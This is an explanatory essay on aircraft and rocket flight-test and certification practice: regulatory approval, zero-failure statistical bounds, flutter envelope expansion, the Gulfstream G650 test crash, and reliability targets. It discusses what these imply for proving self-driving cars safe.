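# Flight-test programmes for aircraft and rockets, and what they imply for self-driving cars

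## What certification asks and what repeated tests can prove

A flight-test programme is a planned series of flights to learn how a new aircraft or rocket behaves and gather evidence that it is fit for use. Aircraft makers take a new design towards its limits in small steps, comparing each result with their calculations before going further. Some developers of reusable rockets fly early versions, lose them, and then redesign. People debating how to prove self-driving cars safe cite both practices as models, though the two rest on different reasoning and come under different laws.

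Some of the confusion in these arguments arises because "certified" and "tested" each have more than one meaning. "Certified" can refer to a regulator's judgement on a design, a customer's judgement on a supplier, or a manufacturer's statement about its own product. "Tested" may mean only that engineers looked for faults, or that they ran the machine often enough to estimate how frequently it fails.

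### Approval for aircraft, rockets and cars

Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, its maker needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the applicant submits the design with test reports and computations. After examining the design and completing all tests and inspections, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must find that the design meets the rules, or that other features compensate for any rule it does not meet. It must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. If a design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

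Flight tests supply part of this evidence. Before the flights that the FAA requires, the applicant must show that the structure complies, finish the ground tests, and give the FAA a report of its own test flights. The required flights are meant to determine whether the aircraft complies with the rules and whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable. The British rule, in *Flight Tests* by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has the same two purposes. For compliance, the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) goes through the regulations one by one, with methods for stalls, minimum control speeds, brakes and many other matters.

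The certificate covers a defined design. A configuration is the exact version of hardware and software to which a body of test evidence applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection and tests* (1964), nobody may change an aircraft between the time the applicant shows that it conforms to the design and the time the FAA receives it for test, unless the FAA agrees. The certificate also includes operating limitations, which keep pilots inside the flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude, weight and load within which the aircraft may fly. The margin is the distance between the worst condition allowed in service and the condition at which the design demonstrably fails or becomes unstable.

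A rocket needs a launch licence, which the FAA also issues, but the FAA decides a narrower question than it does for aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), it grants safety approval if the applicant can launch without jeopardising public health and safety or the safety of property. Separate reviews cover national security and foreign policy, the payload, the environment and the losses an accident could cause. The operator is responsible for whether the rocket works. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes the FAA's focus as public safety and not "mission assurance". The FAA aims to keep the public's risk to a small fraction of everyday risks, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians.

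A rocket with a good chance of breaking up can therefore still qualify, as long as the pieces fall where they endanger nobody. Most launch sites are close to water so that a failed rocket does not fall on populated areas, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Public safety also governs the FAA's decisions after an accident. The agency may let a vehicle fly again while the investigation is still open, after considering factors such as where the debris fell and how the safety-critical systems performed.

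Even when a vehicle carries people, its launch licence does not certify it as safe. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from regulating the safety of those aboard, a ban due to expire in 2028. Under the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006), operators must instead tell the people on board that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reported proposed changes to the launch rules on flight aborts and reentry risks, with a broader overhaul of licensing to follow in 2027.

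Some customers run their own certifications. NASA, the US space agency, certifies rockets for its science missions in three risk categories that depend partly on flight history, and it separately certified SpaceX's Dragon capsule for carrying astronauts. The shared word "certification" misleads people. *Space Safety Certifications*, by Ground Based Space Matters, points out that NASA's certification and the FAA's certification of aircraft involve different laws, processes and standards. An operator can therefore have NASA's certification and still have to warn a private passenger that the government has not certified the vehicle.

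Manufacturers can sell cars in the United States without first getting comparable approval of the design from a regulator. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies on a label permanently attached to the vehicle that it complies with federal safety standards. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

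A label of this kind covers only what the standards cover. This limit matters for an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without a human having to watch the road. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the developer intends the system to work. They are roughly the car's counterpart to a flight envelope. Federal rules for how such systems should drive are still in preparation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on requirements for their behaviour on the road. According to a rulemaking entry on the Office of Management and Budget website, the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, plans to seek public comment on how to assess these systems.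 The agency expects the process to produce objective, repeatable tests of driving competence.

### Three jobs for a test

Every form of approval requires a case that the machine is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes one from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where the main reactor protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of software. The assessors had evidence about how the engineers had produced the software, the results of extensive testing, and an automated analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was sufficient.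 The experts relied on judgement to reach their consensus because no formula existed for combining a code analysis with a test record.

Tests serve such an argument in several ways, most familiarly by finding faults. Testers pick awkward conditions on purpose, and a failure is useful because engineers can then remove its cause. The returns diminish, however, because frequent faults tend to appear early. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system being debugged, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so it had grown less than fourfold while the running time had grown nearly twelvefold. In data from large IBM systems that Littlewood also cites, about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

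A test can also check a prediction. An engineer calculates how far a wing will bend under a given load, a pilot flies the manoeuvre that produces that load, and gauges show whether the calculation was right. A few such tests can provide strong evidence about the conditions between those tested, because the same calculation covers them, but very little about a hazard that the calculation left out.

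Estimating a failure rate takes many trials in conditions like those of ordinary service. Tests that look for faults in deliberately difficult conditions give an unrepresentative sample, as do flights at the edges of the envelope, where airliners in service seldom go. One flight may serve more than one of these purposes. But a developer who has flown 30 times, found a dozen faults and confirmed every structural calculation may still know little about how often the vehicle will fail.

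### The zero-failure bound

How little can be worked out exactly for the simplest record, a run of trials with no failures. Suppose that a machine has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and that the trials do not influence one another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The usual convention, at 95% confidence, is to reject any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value that escapes rejection satisfies

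(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still consistent, at a chosen confidence, with a run of tests that had no failures. At 95% confidence, it is about 3 divided by the number of tests. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood's figures match this formula, with about 4,600 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in a failure probability no worse than one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000.

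If a rocket has flown 30 times without a loss, the short formula gives an upper bound of 10% on its failure rate, and the exact equation gives 9.5%. A rocket that fails one time in ten would still produce such a record about 4% of the time, and one that fails one time in twenty would do so about 21% of the time. A single loss among the 30 flights would raise the bound to about 15%.

| Clean trials | Short formula, 3/n | Exact bound, 95% confidence | Exact bound, 99% confidence |
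|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 4,600 | 0.065% | 0.065% | 0.10% |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. Littlewood points out that engineers can achieve greater reliability than they can demonstrate before service; some systems have been extremely reliable in use, although no test beforehand could have shown that they would be.

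The 95% is also not the probability that this particular rocket fails less than 9.5% of the time. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about the failure rate before the first flight. Littlewood cites an argument of this type, by which a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for as many hours again without failing. By much the same reasoning, the rocket has roughly even odds of getting through its next 30 flights without a loss.

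Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as much failure-free testing. Engineers set a limit of one failure per billion hours for flight-critical aircraft systems, which by the formula requires about three billion failure-free hours. The same arithmetic applies to mileage calculations for cars.

All of this depends on the trials being independent. Thirty flights along one trajectory in similar weather may provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials. The problem is worse with software because, as Littlewood explains, a program that has failed on a given input will generally fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. Successes repeat in the same way. A developer therefore learns much less from driving a car over the same quiet mile a thousand times than from driving it over a thousand different miles.

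The formula also assumes that the system does not change. A repair may fix a fault or introduce a worse one, and earlier test results cannot show which. Reliability growth models extrapolate the trend across successive versions of a program, but most assume that the repairs work. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends conservatively treating the repaired program as new and counting only failure-free operation since the last fix. Under that rule, a developer who modifies a rocket after every flight can never count more than one flight.

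Finally, the trials have to resemble future use. Reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and Littlewood knows of no way to measure it in one environment and predict it for another. At Sizewell B, the tests available to the assessors were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so the assessors could not estimate a failure rate from them. A statistical test on the scale of 46,000 demands came only after licensing. Similarly, failure-free miles on dry suburban streets put a bound on an automated driving system's failure rate only in those conditions.

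People disagree about what flight-test practice implies for self-driving cars. Some think developers can earn trust through staged driving, starting in a narrow operational design domain with a human ready to take over, then removing the human and widening the domain as the record grows. Others think a regulator should examine both the design and the record and approve the system before it enters service, as the FAA does with airliners. The two sides disagree about how much a count of flights or miles proves, given that the upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly even when no failures occur. They also disagree about whether a record still counts after a design change, which matters for cars because developers keep revising the software. Their third disagreement is about who bears the risk of testing, since a rocket's operator can keep people away from the flight path, but a car under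 test shares the street with pedestrians and drivers who never agreed to take part.

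## The aircraft maker's case: raising speed and load in steps to check an analysis

Aircraft makers do not count flights to prove that a wing will stay attached. If a new airliner flies 3,000 test hours without a structural failure, the 3/n formula rules out only failure rates above about one per 1,000 hours, which is a million times the limit for flight-critical systems.

Makers calculate how the structure will behave and check the calculation at selected conditions on the ground and in the air. Over most of the flight envelope, the forces on a wing change smoothly with speed, so a wing that behaves as calculated at 300 and 320 knots will very likely do so at 310. The calculation also covers conditions too dangerous to test in flight, such as high speed with a broken engine mount.

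In flight, engineers check the calculation through envelope expansion, testing at gradually more severe conditions and using the data from each step to decide whether the next is safe. Flutter testing is the most complete example. Flutter is a vibration of a wing, tail or control surface that draws energy from the airflow. When a wing bends and twists at the same time, the twist changes the lift, and at certain speeds the changing lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving. Each swing is then larger than the last, and the structure often breaks.

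In the early years of aviation, Kehoe recounts in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995), pilots flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it was stable. In 1935 Von Schlippe, working in Germany, instead vibrated an aircraft at its resonant frequencies at progressively higher speeds and plotted how far it shook at each one, expecting the curve to climb steeply as flutter approached. German testers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed, probably because the equipment did not shake the structure adequately and the instruments recorded its response poorly. Test crews still shake the structure, measure its response and analyse the result for signs of instability.

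### From the calculation to the next speed

Engineers start with a computer model of the structure's stiffness and mass and the air forces on it. They use it to calculate the structure's modes, which are the natural patterns in which it vibrates, such as a wing bending up and down or twisting along its length. For each mode, they calculate the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away, across the range of speeds and altitudes. The vibration fades if the damping is positive, continues unchanged if it is zero, and grows if it is negative, which is called flutter.

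US rules require freedom from flutter up to 15% above the design dive speed, which is already higher than any speed pilots may use in normal service. The FAA's guidance on how makers can comply, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), applies the 15% to equivalent airspeed, which corrects for air density so that a given speed means the same air pressure on the structure at any altitude. Because the pressure grows with the square of the speed, 15% more speed means about 32% more pressure (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Flight tests go only as far as the maximum demonstrated dive speed, which is no higher than the design dive speed, so the evidence for the 15% margin comes mostly from analysis, supported by wind-tunnel models where the air forces are hard to calculate.

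Analysts often present their results by plotting how much damping the structure itself would have to supply to stop each mode from growing. Below the design dive speed, no significant mode should need any. Between that speed and 15% above it, a mode may need up to 0.03, the amount the FAA assumes the structure has. This equals 1.5% of critical damping. Critical damping is the amount at which a displaced structure would return to its rest position without swinging past it.

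The analysis has to cover the aircraft in many conditions, including damaged ones. Engineers vary the fuel and payload, add ice and stop engines. They also assume breakages, such as the loss of one element of the structure holding an engine, or of two hydraulic systems at once where the controls help to prevent flutter. They must include other combinations of failures too, unless the maker shows that these are extremely improbable, meaning less than one in a billion per flight hour. The required range of speeds is narrower for the damaged states, but a crew still could not safely fly most of them. The case for a model is strongest here, because a fleet might fly for decades without meeting a particular combination of faults, and its record would then hold almost no evidence of what happens when the combination occurs.

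Next, engineers shake the complete aircraft on the ground. They support it so that its rocking on the supports does not mix with its own bending, attach shakers, and measure the motion at enough points to reconstruct the shape, frequency and damping of each mode. Suppose the model predicts 3.0 cycles per second for the wing's first bending mode, but the measured frequency is 2.7. Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so if the modelled mass is right, the real wing is about 19% less stiff than the model. The engineers can then correct the model before the first flight. But a ground test does not measure the air forces, which supply the energy for flutter.

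The first flutter flights therefore take place well below the speeds at which the model predicts flutter. The crew holds a steady speed and altitude and excites the structure, while engineers on the ground watch the response by radio. They can't tell whether a mode is losing damping unless something disturbs it. Pilots can jerk the controls, but this seldom excites modes above about 10 cycles per second. Makers have also used small rockets, moving weights, vanes on the wingtips and electronic commands to the control surfaces.

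In two cases, flutter tests gave misleadingly clean results because they did not disturb the structure enough. Kehoe describes a test of a vertical stabiliser in the 1950s in which the crew pulsed the rudder at one speed without incident, then set off flutter with small rockets at a speed 5 knots lower. They had already flown past the flutter speed without knowing it. In 1986 a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, passed flutter tests that relied on control pulses and natural turbulence, but its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently on a later flight in rough weather.

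To measure damping, engineers record how quickly the vibration fades after a disturbance. If two successive peaks have heights x₁ and x₂, and ζ is the damping as a fraction of critical, then for light damping

ln(x₁/x₂) ≈ 2πζ

Peaks of 10 and 7.3 units give ln(1.37) ≈ 0.315, which corresponds to damping of about 5% of critical. Real signals contain noise and several modes, so computers fit the frequency and damping of each mode to the whole record. Weak excitation makes the estimates worse. On the F-16XL, an experimental fighter, light-to-moderate turbulence excited only one mode well, and the damping estimates were lower than those obtained with excitation from a wingtip vane.

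The engineers then compare the damping with the prediction and decide whether to clear the next speed. The readings in this table are invented. They describe one mode of an imaginary aircraft with a design dive speed of 380 knots, so the analysis must show that the aircraft is free from flutter up to 437 knots. The crew also intends to reach 380 knots in flight. The FAA sets no minimum for damping in flight tests. This team decided in advance to stop if a reading falls more than one percentage point below the prediction.

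| Equivalent airspeed (knots) | Predicted damping (% of critical) | Measured damping (% of critical) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.0 | 5.2 | Clear to 280 |
| 280 | 5.4 | 5.3 | Clear to 310 |
| 310 | 5.6 | 5.5 | Clear to 330 |
| 330 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Clear to 350 |
| 350 | 5.2 | 3.9 | Stop |
| 365 | 4.8 | – | Not flown |
| 380 | 4.4 | – | Not flown |

At 3.9% damping, each swing is still about 22% smaller than the one before, which is not alarming in itself. The crew stops because the model no longer describes the aircraft. A straight line through the last two readings reaches zero damping at about 421 knots, and a curve through the last three reaches it at about 389. Both speeds are above 380, so the crew might well fly the two remaining points and land safely. But both are below 437, so the aircraft probably lacks the required margin, and a team that only counted safe flights would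 miss this. Before anyone flies at 365 knots, the engineers have to find the cause, perhaps a joint that is less stiff than they assumed. They then correct the model, check that it reproduces all five readings, and calculate the margin again.

### How early the readings reveal the danger

The gap between 389 and 421 knots in the invented example reflects a real difficulty. Kehoe writes that flutter testing is still hazardous because crews have to fly close to the flutter speed before they can detect the approaching instability, engineers cannot accurately extrapolate damping from lower speeds, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

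Engineers have devised ways to predict the flutter speed from readings at lower speeds. Until 2001 they had little evidence of how well these worked in flight, because test crews rarely went near enough to flutter to find the actual flutter speed. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center therefore built an expendable wing. The Aerostructures Test Wing was about 46 centimetres long and weighed 1.2 kilograms, with a fibreglass skin, a foam core and a carbon-fibre boom at the tip. It flew mounted on an F-15 fighter. Patches on its surfaces shook it at 5 to 35 cycles per second, and 18 strain gauges and three accelerometers recorded the response.

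*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) reports that over four flights the crew held 21 test points, at Mach 0.50 to 0.83 (fractions of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 10,000 to 20,000 feet. At each point they recorded the wing's response to turbulence for 30 seconds and to the patches for 60 seconds. On the last flight, flutter destroyed the wing at about 460 knots equivalent airspeed.

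Lind then compared five methods of prediction. Four of them use only flight data:

- Damping extrapolation fits a curve to the damping readings and finds the speed at which it reaches zero.
- The envelope function tracks the outline of the decaying vibration, which spreads out as damping falls.
- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin combines the frequencies and damping of two modes into one number that reaches zero at flutter.
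- The discrete-time method derives a similar number from the response to turbulence.

The fifth method, the flutterometer, combines flight data with a theoretical model. It measures how far the model's response differs from the aircraft's, treats the difference as uncertainty in the model, and calculates the lowest speed at which flutter could occur given that uncertainty. Lind helped develop it, which is a reason to look at the figures as well as the conclusions.

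In one comparison, each method used data from only one Mach number. The table gives the predicted flutter speeds in feet per second.

| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Envelope function | Zimmerman–Weissenburger | Discrete-time | Flutterometer | Reference flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 732 | none | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | 696 | none | 715 | 697 | 705 |
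| 0.65 | none | none | none | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | none | none | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | none | 837 | 843 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 884 | 870 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

At Mach 0.65, three of the methods that used only flight data gave no valid answer, and the discrete-time method was wrong by a factor of almost four. Poor data was part of the problem, as only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping reading for the bending mode, the one that eventually went unstable. At Mach 0.80, all five methods came within about 2% of the reference speed. Damping extrapolation, the envelope function and the discrete-time method slightly overestimated the flutter speed, which is the dangerous direction, but the errors were small compared with a 15% margin.

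The flutterometer's predictions were slightly too low at every Mach number. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the other reference speeds come from a model and assumptions about the wing. Because the flutterometer also uses a model, its accuracy at lower Mach numbers is weaker evidence than it appears.

Lind also ran the methods as a test team might, adding each new data point to all the earlier ones. Below 350 knots, about three-quarters of the speed at which the wing broke, the predictions from flight data alone were scattered and sometimes invalid, and the damping readings showed no sign of instability until the wing neared that speed. Above it, these predictions converged on 460 knots, with damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin doing particularly well. The flutterometer's estimate was reasonable and conservative almost from the start, but it barely changed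 afterwards and never converged on the true speed. Lind suggests relying on the flutterometer at low speeds and on the flight data as the test nears the predicted flutter speed.

The test covered a single small wing that fluttered once, below the speed of sound, and its predicted flutter speeds were very sensitive to small changes in how its mass was distributed. Still, the result supports an important part of the aircraft makers' argument, because for most of the increase in speed the readings alone gave no useful warning, and only the method that included a model of the wing gave a bound that a crew could have used.

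A model can also leave out an effect. The FAA tells makers to look during flight tests for effects they cannot yet analyse well, including shock waves, buffeting and a rapid vibration of the control surfaces known as buzz. Flutter has also surprised the makers of modern aircraft. Kehoe lists flutter of the vertical fin on the F-117 stealth fighter and the E-6, a US Navy aircraft.

### Testing strength on the ground

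Makers can physically test the margin for strength, unlike the margin for flutter. The airworthiness rules define limit load as the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and they generally require the structure to carry 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. At limit load, the structure must not suffer harmful permanent bending. Makers typically mount an airframe in a rig and pull on it with hydraulic jacks, raising the load in steps and comparing strain gauge readings with the calculation. Because no one is on board, they can raise the load to 1.5 times limit load, and they sometimes continue until the wing breaks.

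This test is almost worthless as a statistical sample, because one success, put into the zero-failure equation, leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Engineers still trust it because the load is 1.5 times the highest they expect in service, and because the strain readings show whether the load travels through the structure as they calculated. They also assume that the factory will build every other wing to the same design and standard. The rules let a maker rely on analysis alone only for types of structure where experience has shown that the analysis is reliable.

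The margins for strength and for flutter thus rest on different evidence. A static test can reach 1.5 times limit load because jacks can imitate steady air loads. Jacks cannot imitate how air responds to a vibrating wing, so engineers rely on calculation for flutter between the highest speed flown and the required 15% margin.

### When the prediction is wrong

Envelope expansion protects a crew only if someone stops the tests when the aircraft doesn't behave as predicted. Under 14 CFR 21.35(e), a maker seeking a certificate must stop flight tests when it finds noncompliance that could make further data meaningless or further testing unduly hazardous, and it may resume only after showing that it has taken corrective action. But crews do much of the early expansion during the maker's own development flying, which the FAA does not treat as part of certification, and there the company largely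 decides whether to stop.

Four people died in this kind of flight testing on 2 April 2011, when a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed on takeoff at Roswell, New Mexico. The crew had set one engine to idle to simulate a failure. As the aircraft left the ground, its right wing stalled, and the wingtip dropped and struck the runway. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) explains what went wrong.

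A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Close to the ground, it stalls at a smaller angle. Gulfstream estimated that the wing would stall at 14.7° away from the ground and subtracted 1.6° for the effect of the ground, to predict a stall at 13.1°. The wing actually stalled at about 11.2°. The stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column to warn of a stall, was set to come on at 12.3°, so the pilots had no warning until after the stall had begun.

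The company had earlier used a correction of 2°, based on wind-tunnel tests and previous aircraft. In March 2011 the engineer leading the takeoff tests reduced it to 1.6°, apparently on the mistaken assumption that the wing could produce as much lift near the ground as away from it. Calculations after the accident put the correction at up to 3.25°. Gulfstream had also raised the stick shaker's threshold that month because the shaker kept interrupting tests. This cut the supposed margin between the warning and the stall from 1.5° to 0.8°.

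Gulfstream's target takeoff speeds were also wrong. The company had guaranteed that the jet could take off within 6,000 feet, which required it to be flying fairly slowly as it passed 35 feet above the ground. The target for the accident run was 135 knots. Engineers had set the targets at the legal minimum, using a method from an earlier programme, and had not checked them in a simulator. After the accident, Gulfstream recalculated the target for the same conditions as 150 knots.

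Two earlier flights had shown that the predicted stall angle was too high. In November 2010 the aircraft rolled to the right just after liftoff. Later analysis showed that it had stalled at 11.6°, but at the time the team blamed the pilot for raising the nose too far and immediately repeated the test. In March 2011 the aircraft stalled at 11° and rolled again. The pilots, still in the cockpit, thought it had stalled. The lead engineer and one of the pilots then looked at the data and saw that the angle of attack had stayed about 1.5° below the predicted stall angle. They trusted the prediction, so they concluded that the wing had not stalled and blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because a system that steadies the aircraft's nose was switched off.

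The NTSB quotes a rule from the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual that after an unexpected result, "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". Gulfstream had analysed similar rolls in two earlier programmes, but for the G650 it had no adequate process to ensure that senior engineers reviewed an event like this before high-risk tests continued.

On the day of the accident the crew did proceed in small steps. They attempted 12 takeoffs, adjusting the technique from one to the next, and on every completed run the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots too fast at 35 feet. To bring the speed down, the pilot spent less and less time at the initial target of 9° nose-up before raising the nose further. Two runs before the accident, the angle of attack peaked at 10.3°. On the final run the pilot made almost the same control movements, but the nose was about 1° higher at liftoff, and the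 wing stalled.

Small steps did not help because the team measured its progress by the speed at 35 feet. As the pilot raised the nose sooner to reach the target speed, the wing came closer to stalling. The stick shaker and the pitch limit on the pilots' display could not warn them either, because Gulfstream had set both too high for flight near the ground. The lead engineer had told the team to abandon a run if the nose reached 11° early in the takeoff. But this limit was not on the test cards, the staff disagreed about how long the 9° target applied, and nobody in the ground trailer was assigned to watch for either.

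The NTSB also blamed schedule pressure, which Gulfstream's management processes had failed to counterbalance. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility but denied that the schedule had contributed to the accident, though it allowed that an ambitious timetable might have made people reluctant to question assumptions. A defender of stepwise testing could fairly reply that Gulfstream had departed from the method, because it continued without properly analysing flight data from which it could have worked out the true stall angle. Even so, the method's safety depends on people being willing to halt a programme over an odd reading from a flight that ended safely.

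Gulfstream suspended its takeoff and landing performance tests until December 2011. When they resumed, engineers at the test site compared each takeoff with a simulation in real time. They had instructions to stop testing if the aircraft behaved abnormally, and not to resume until they could explain why. The company raised the takeoff speeds and increased maximum takeoff thrust by 5% to limit the extra runway the higher speeds would need. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012.

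## What test hours add, and how twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Envelope expansion shows how an aircraft behaves near its limits. It reveals much less about whether the pumps, valves, displays and engines will keep working through months of ordinary flights, as parts wear and crews use these systems in combinations nobody planned. Makers test this by flying the finished aircraft much as an airline would.

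### Flying to find early faults

The FAA calls this function and reliability testing. In its flight test guide, the FAA defines functioning properly as doing the intended job without introducing a hazard, and reliability as continuing to do so in service. An aircraft with a new type of turbine engine must fly at least 300 hours of these tests, and other aircraft at least 150. The same set of engines must complete all 300 hours, so that wear has time to build up.

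Normally a single aircraft, built to the production standard, flies the whole test, and an FAA pilot takes part in every flight. The crew operates the equipment repeatedly in the sequences likely in service, sometimes switching off items that airlines may legally fly without. They also look for places where a pilot could make a mistake or have too much to do. Mechanics follow the normal maintenance procedures and inspect for parts that are starting to fail. Either the maker or the FAA logs every defect.

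The FAA can also give partial credit for other flying, with more credit for hours in which the crew works the aircraft hard. Two hours of airline crew training count as one official hour, as do five hours of miscellaneous flying.

These tests are meant to catch flaws that would otherwise appear "in the very early life of an airplane", according to the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), which extended the requirement to small turbine aircraft. The FAA's main evidence was the Eclipse EA-500, a light jet that had been exempt, though Eclipse had volunteered for a shorter, 200-hour programme, with half the hours flown after certification. An FAA team later examined 85 reports of trouble in service over about ten months and found that most concerned reliability rather than breaches of the minimum standards.

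One Eclipse fault affected the probes that measure airspeed and angle of attack. The FAA estimated a 70–75% chance that a mandatory programme would have found it. Fixing it across 264 aircraft cost an estimated $2.5 million, compared with about $317,000 for a typical 165-hour test. Cessna, another aircraft maker, objected that the test flights would probably find nothing new on a simple aircraft with a proven engine. The FAA replied that Cessna had supplied no data showing that the costs outweighed the benefits.

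The FAA's estimate also indicates how common a fault must be for these tests to find it. If a fault appears at a constant rate and has a 70% chance of being seen in 165 hours, it appears about once every 137 hours on average. A fault a thousand times rarer would have only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in that time.

Airlines must make their own proving flights before they carry passengers on a new type. Under the eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests*, a type not yet proven in airline service needs at least 100 hours of these flights, including at least 10 at night and landings at airports along the intended routes. The FAA can reduce the total if the airline shows enough proficiency, but it can't reduce the night hours. An airline must also normally fly 50 hours for each kind of operation it plans, and again if the type has changed materially. It may carry cargo on proving flights with approval,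 but no ordinary passengers. The flights test the airline's crews, mechanics and dispatchers as well as the aircraft.

### The A350 and the 777X

Whole test programmes are much longer than the required minimum. Airbus flew five A350-900s for more than 2,600 hours before European regulators certified the type in September 2014. Boeing's 777-9, the first model of its 777X family, made its maiden flight in January 2020. Four test aircraft had flown about 3,500 hours on more than 1,200 flights by July 2024, when the FAA first authorised its own pilots to join the certification flights.

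The extra flying has exposed faults. In August 2024 Boeing found damage to a titanium link that carries an engine's thrust to the airframe, then found cracks in the same part on other test aircraft. It grounded the test aircraft until January 2025. Later, a seal in the engine, General Electric's GE9X, wore out sooner than expected. According to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, the engine maker had redesigned the seal by September 2026 and expected the FAA to certify it within months. Boeing could meanwhile use engines with the old seal for certification tests.

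Boeing still planned to put the 777X into service in 2027. But on 27 October 2026, the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (2026) reported that Boeing's chief executive had said the FAA had not yet authorised the company to complete the certification flights. The German trade site airliners.de, in *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, attributed further delays to the engine, which was still awaiting approval. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* also described certification as heading for another delay.

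### From one in 100 to one in a billion

Suppose that an aircraft completes its 300 hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n formula, this rules out only failure rates above about one per 100 hours, ten million times the limit of one per billion hours for failures that would destroy the aircraft. No practical amount of testing could close the gap, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed for software.

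The target came from accident records, with some rounding. When British regulators first set such limits, airliners had a serious accident about once every million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours.

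Less severe failures may happen more often. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, may happen about once in ten million hours. A "major" failure, which significantly increases the crew's work, may happen about once in 100,000 hours. The maker therefore has to decide how severe each failure would be before setting its limit.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance on how to do this. Engineers list each function of the aircraft's systems and ask what would happen if it stopped, or operated when it should not. For each dangerous outcome, they work backwards through the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. The design must not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

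Redundancy makes the required numbers possible. Imagine an aircraft with three hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three during a one-hour flight is

(1/10,000)³ = 1 in a trillion

But suppose one failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other two systems, such as a fire where the pipes run close together. The chance of losing all three is then at least one in ten million, a hundred times too high. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa and the debris disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. More than 110 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City. For engine bursts, the FAA has separate rules that require makers to limit the damage through design, rather than relying on this kind of probability calculation.

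Backups that fail unnoticed are another weakness. Suppose a main device and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, but a failed backup goes unnoticed until a mechanic checks it. With a check every 1,000 hours, the backup is out of action about 0.5% of the time, and the crew would lose both devices about five times in 100 million hours, which is 50 times too often. Checking every 10 hours would cut that to once in two billion hours, so a maintenance schedule can be part of the safety case.

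Three computers running the same faulty program will all make the same mistake, so this arithmetic does not work for software. Regulators therefore ask for more rigorous development as the consequences of an error grow, rather than assigning software a failure probability. The industry standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical software. For example, developers must trace each line of code to a requirement and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Meeting these objectives makes errors less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much.

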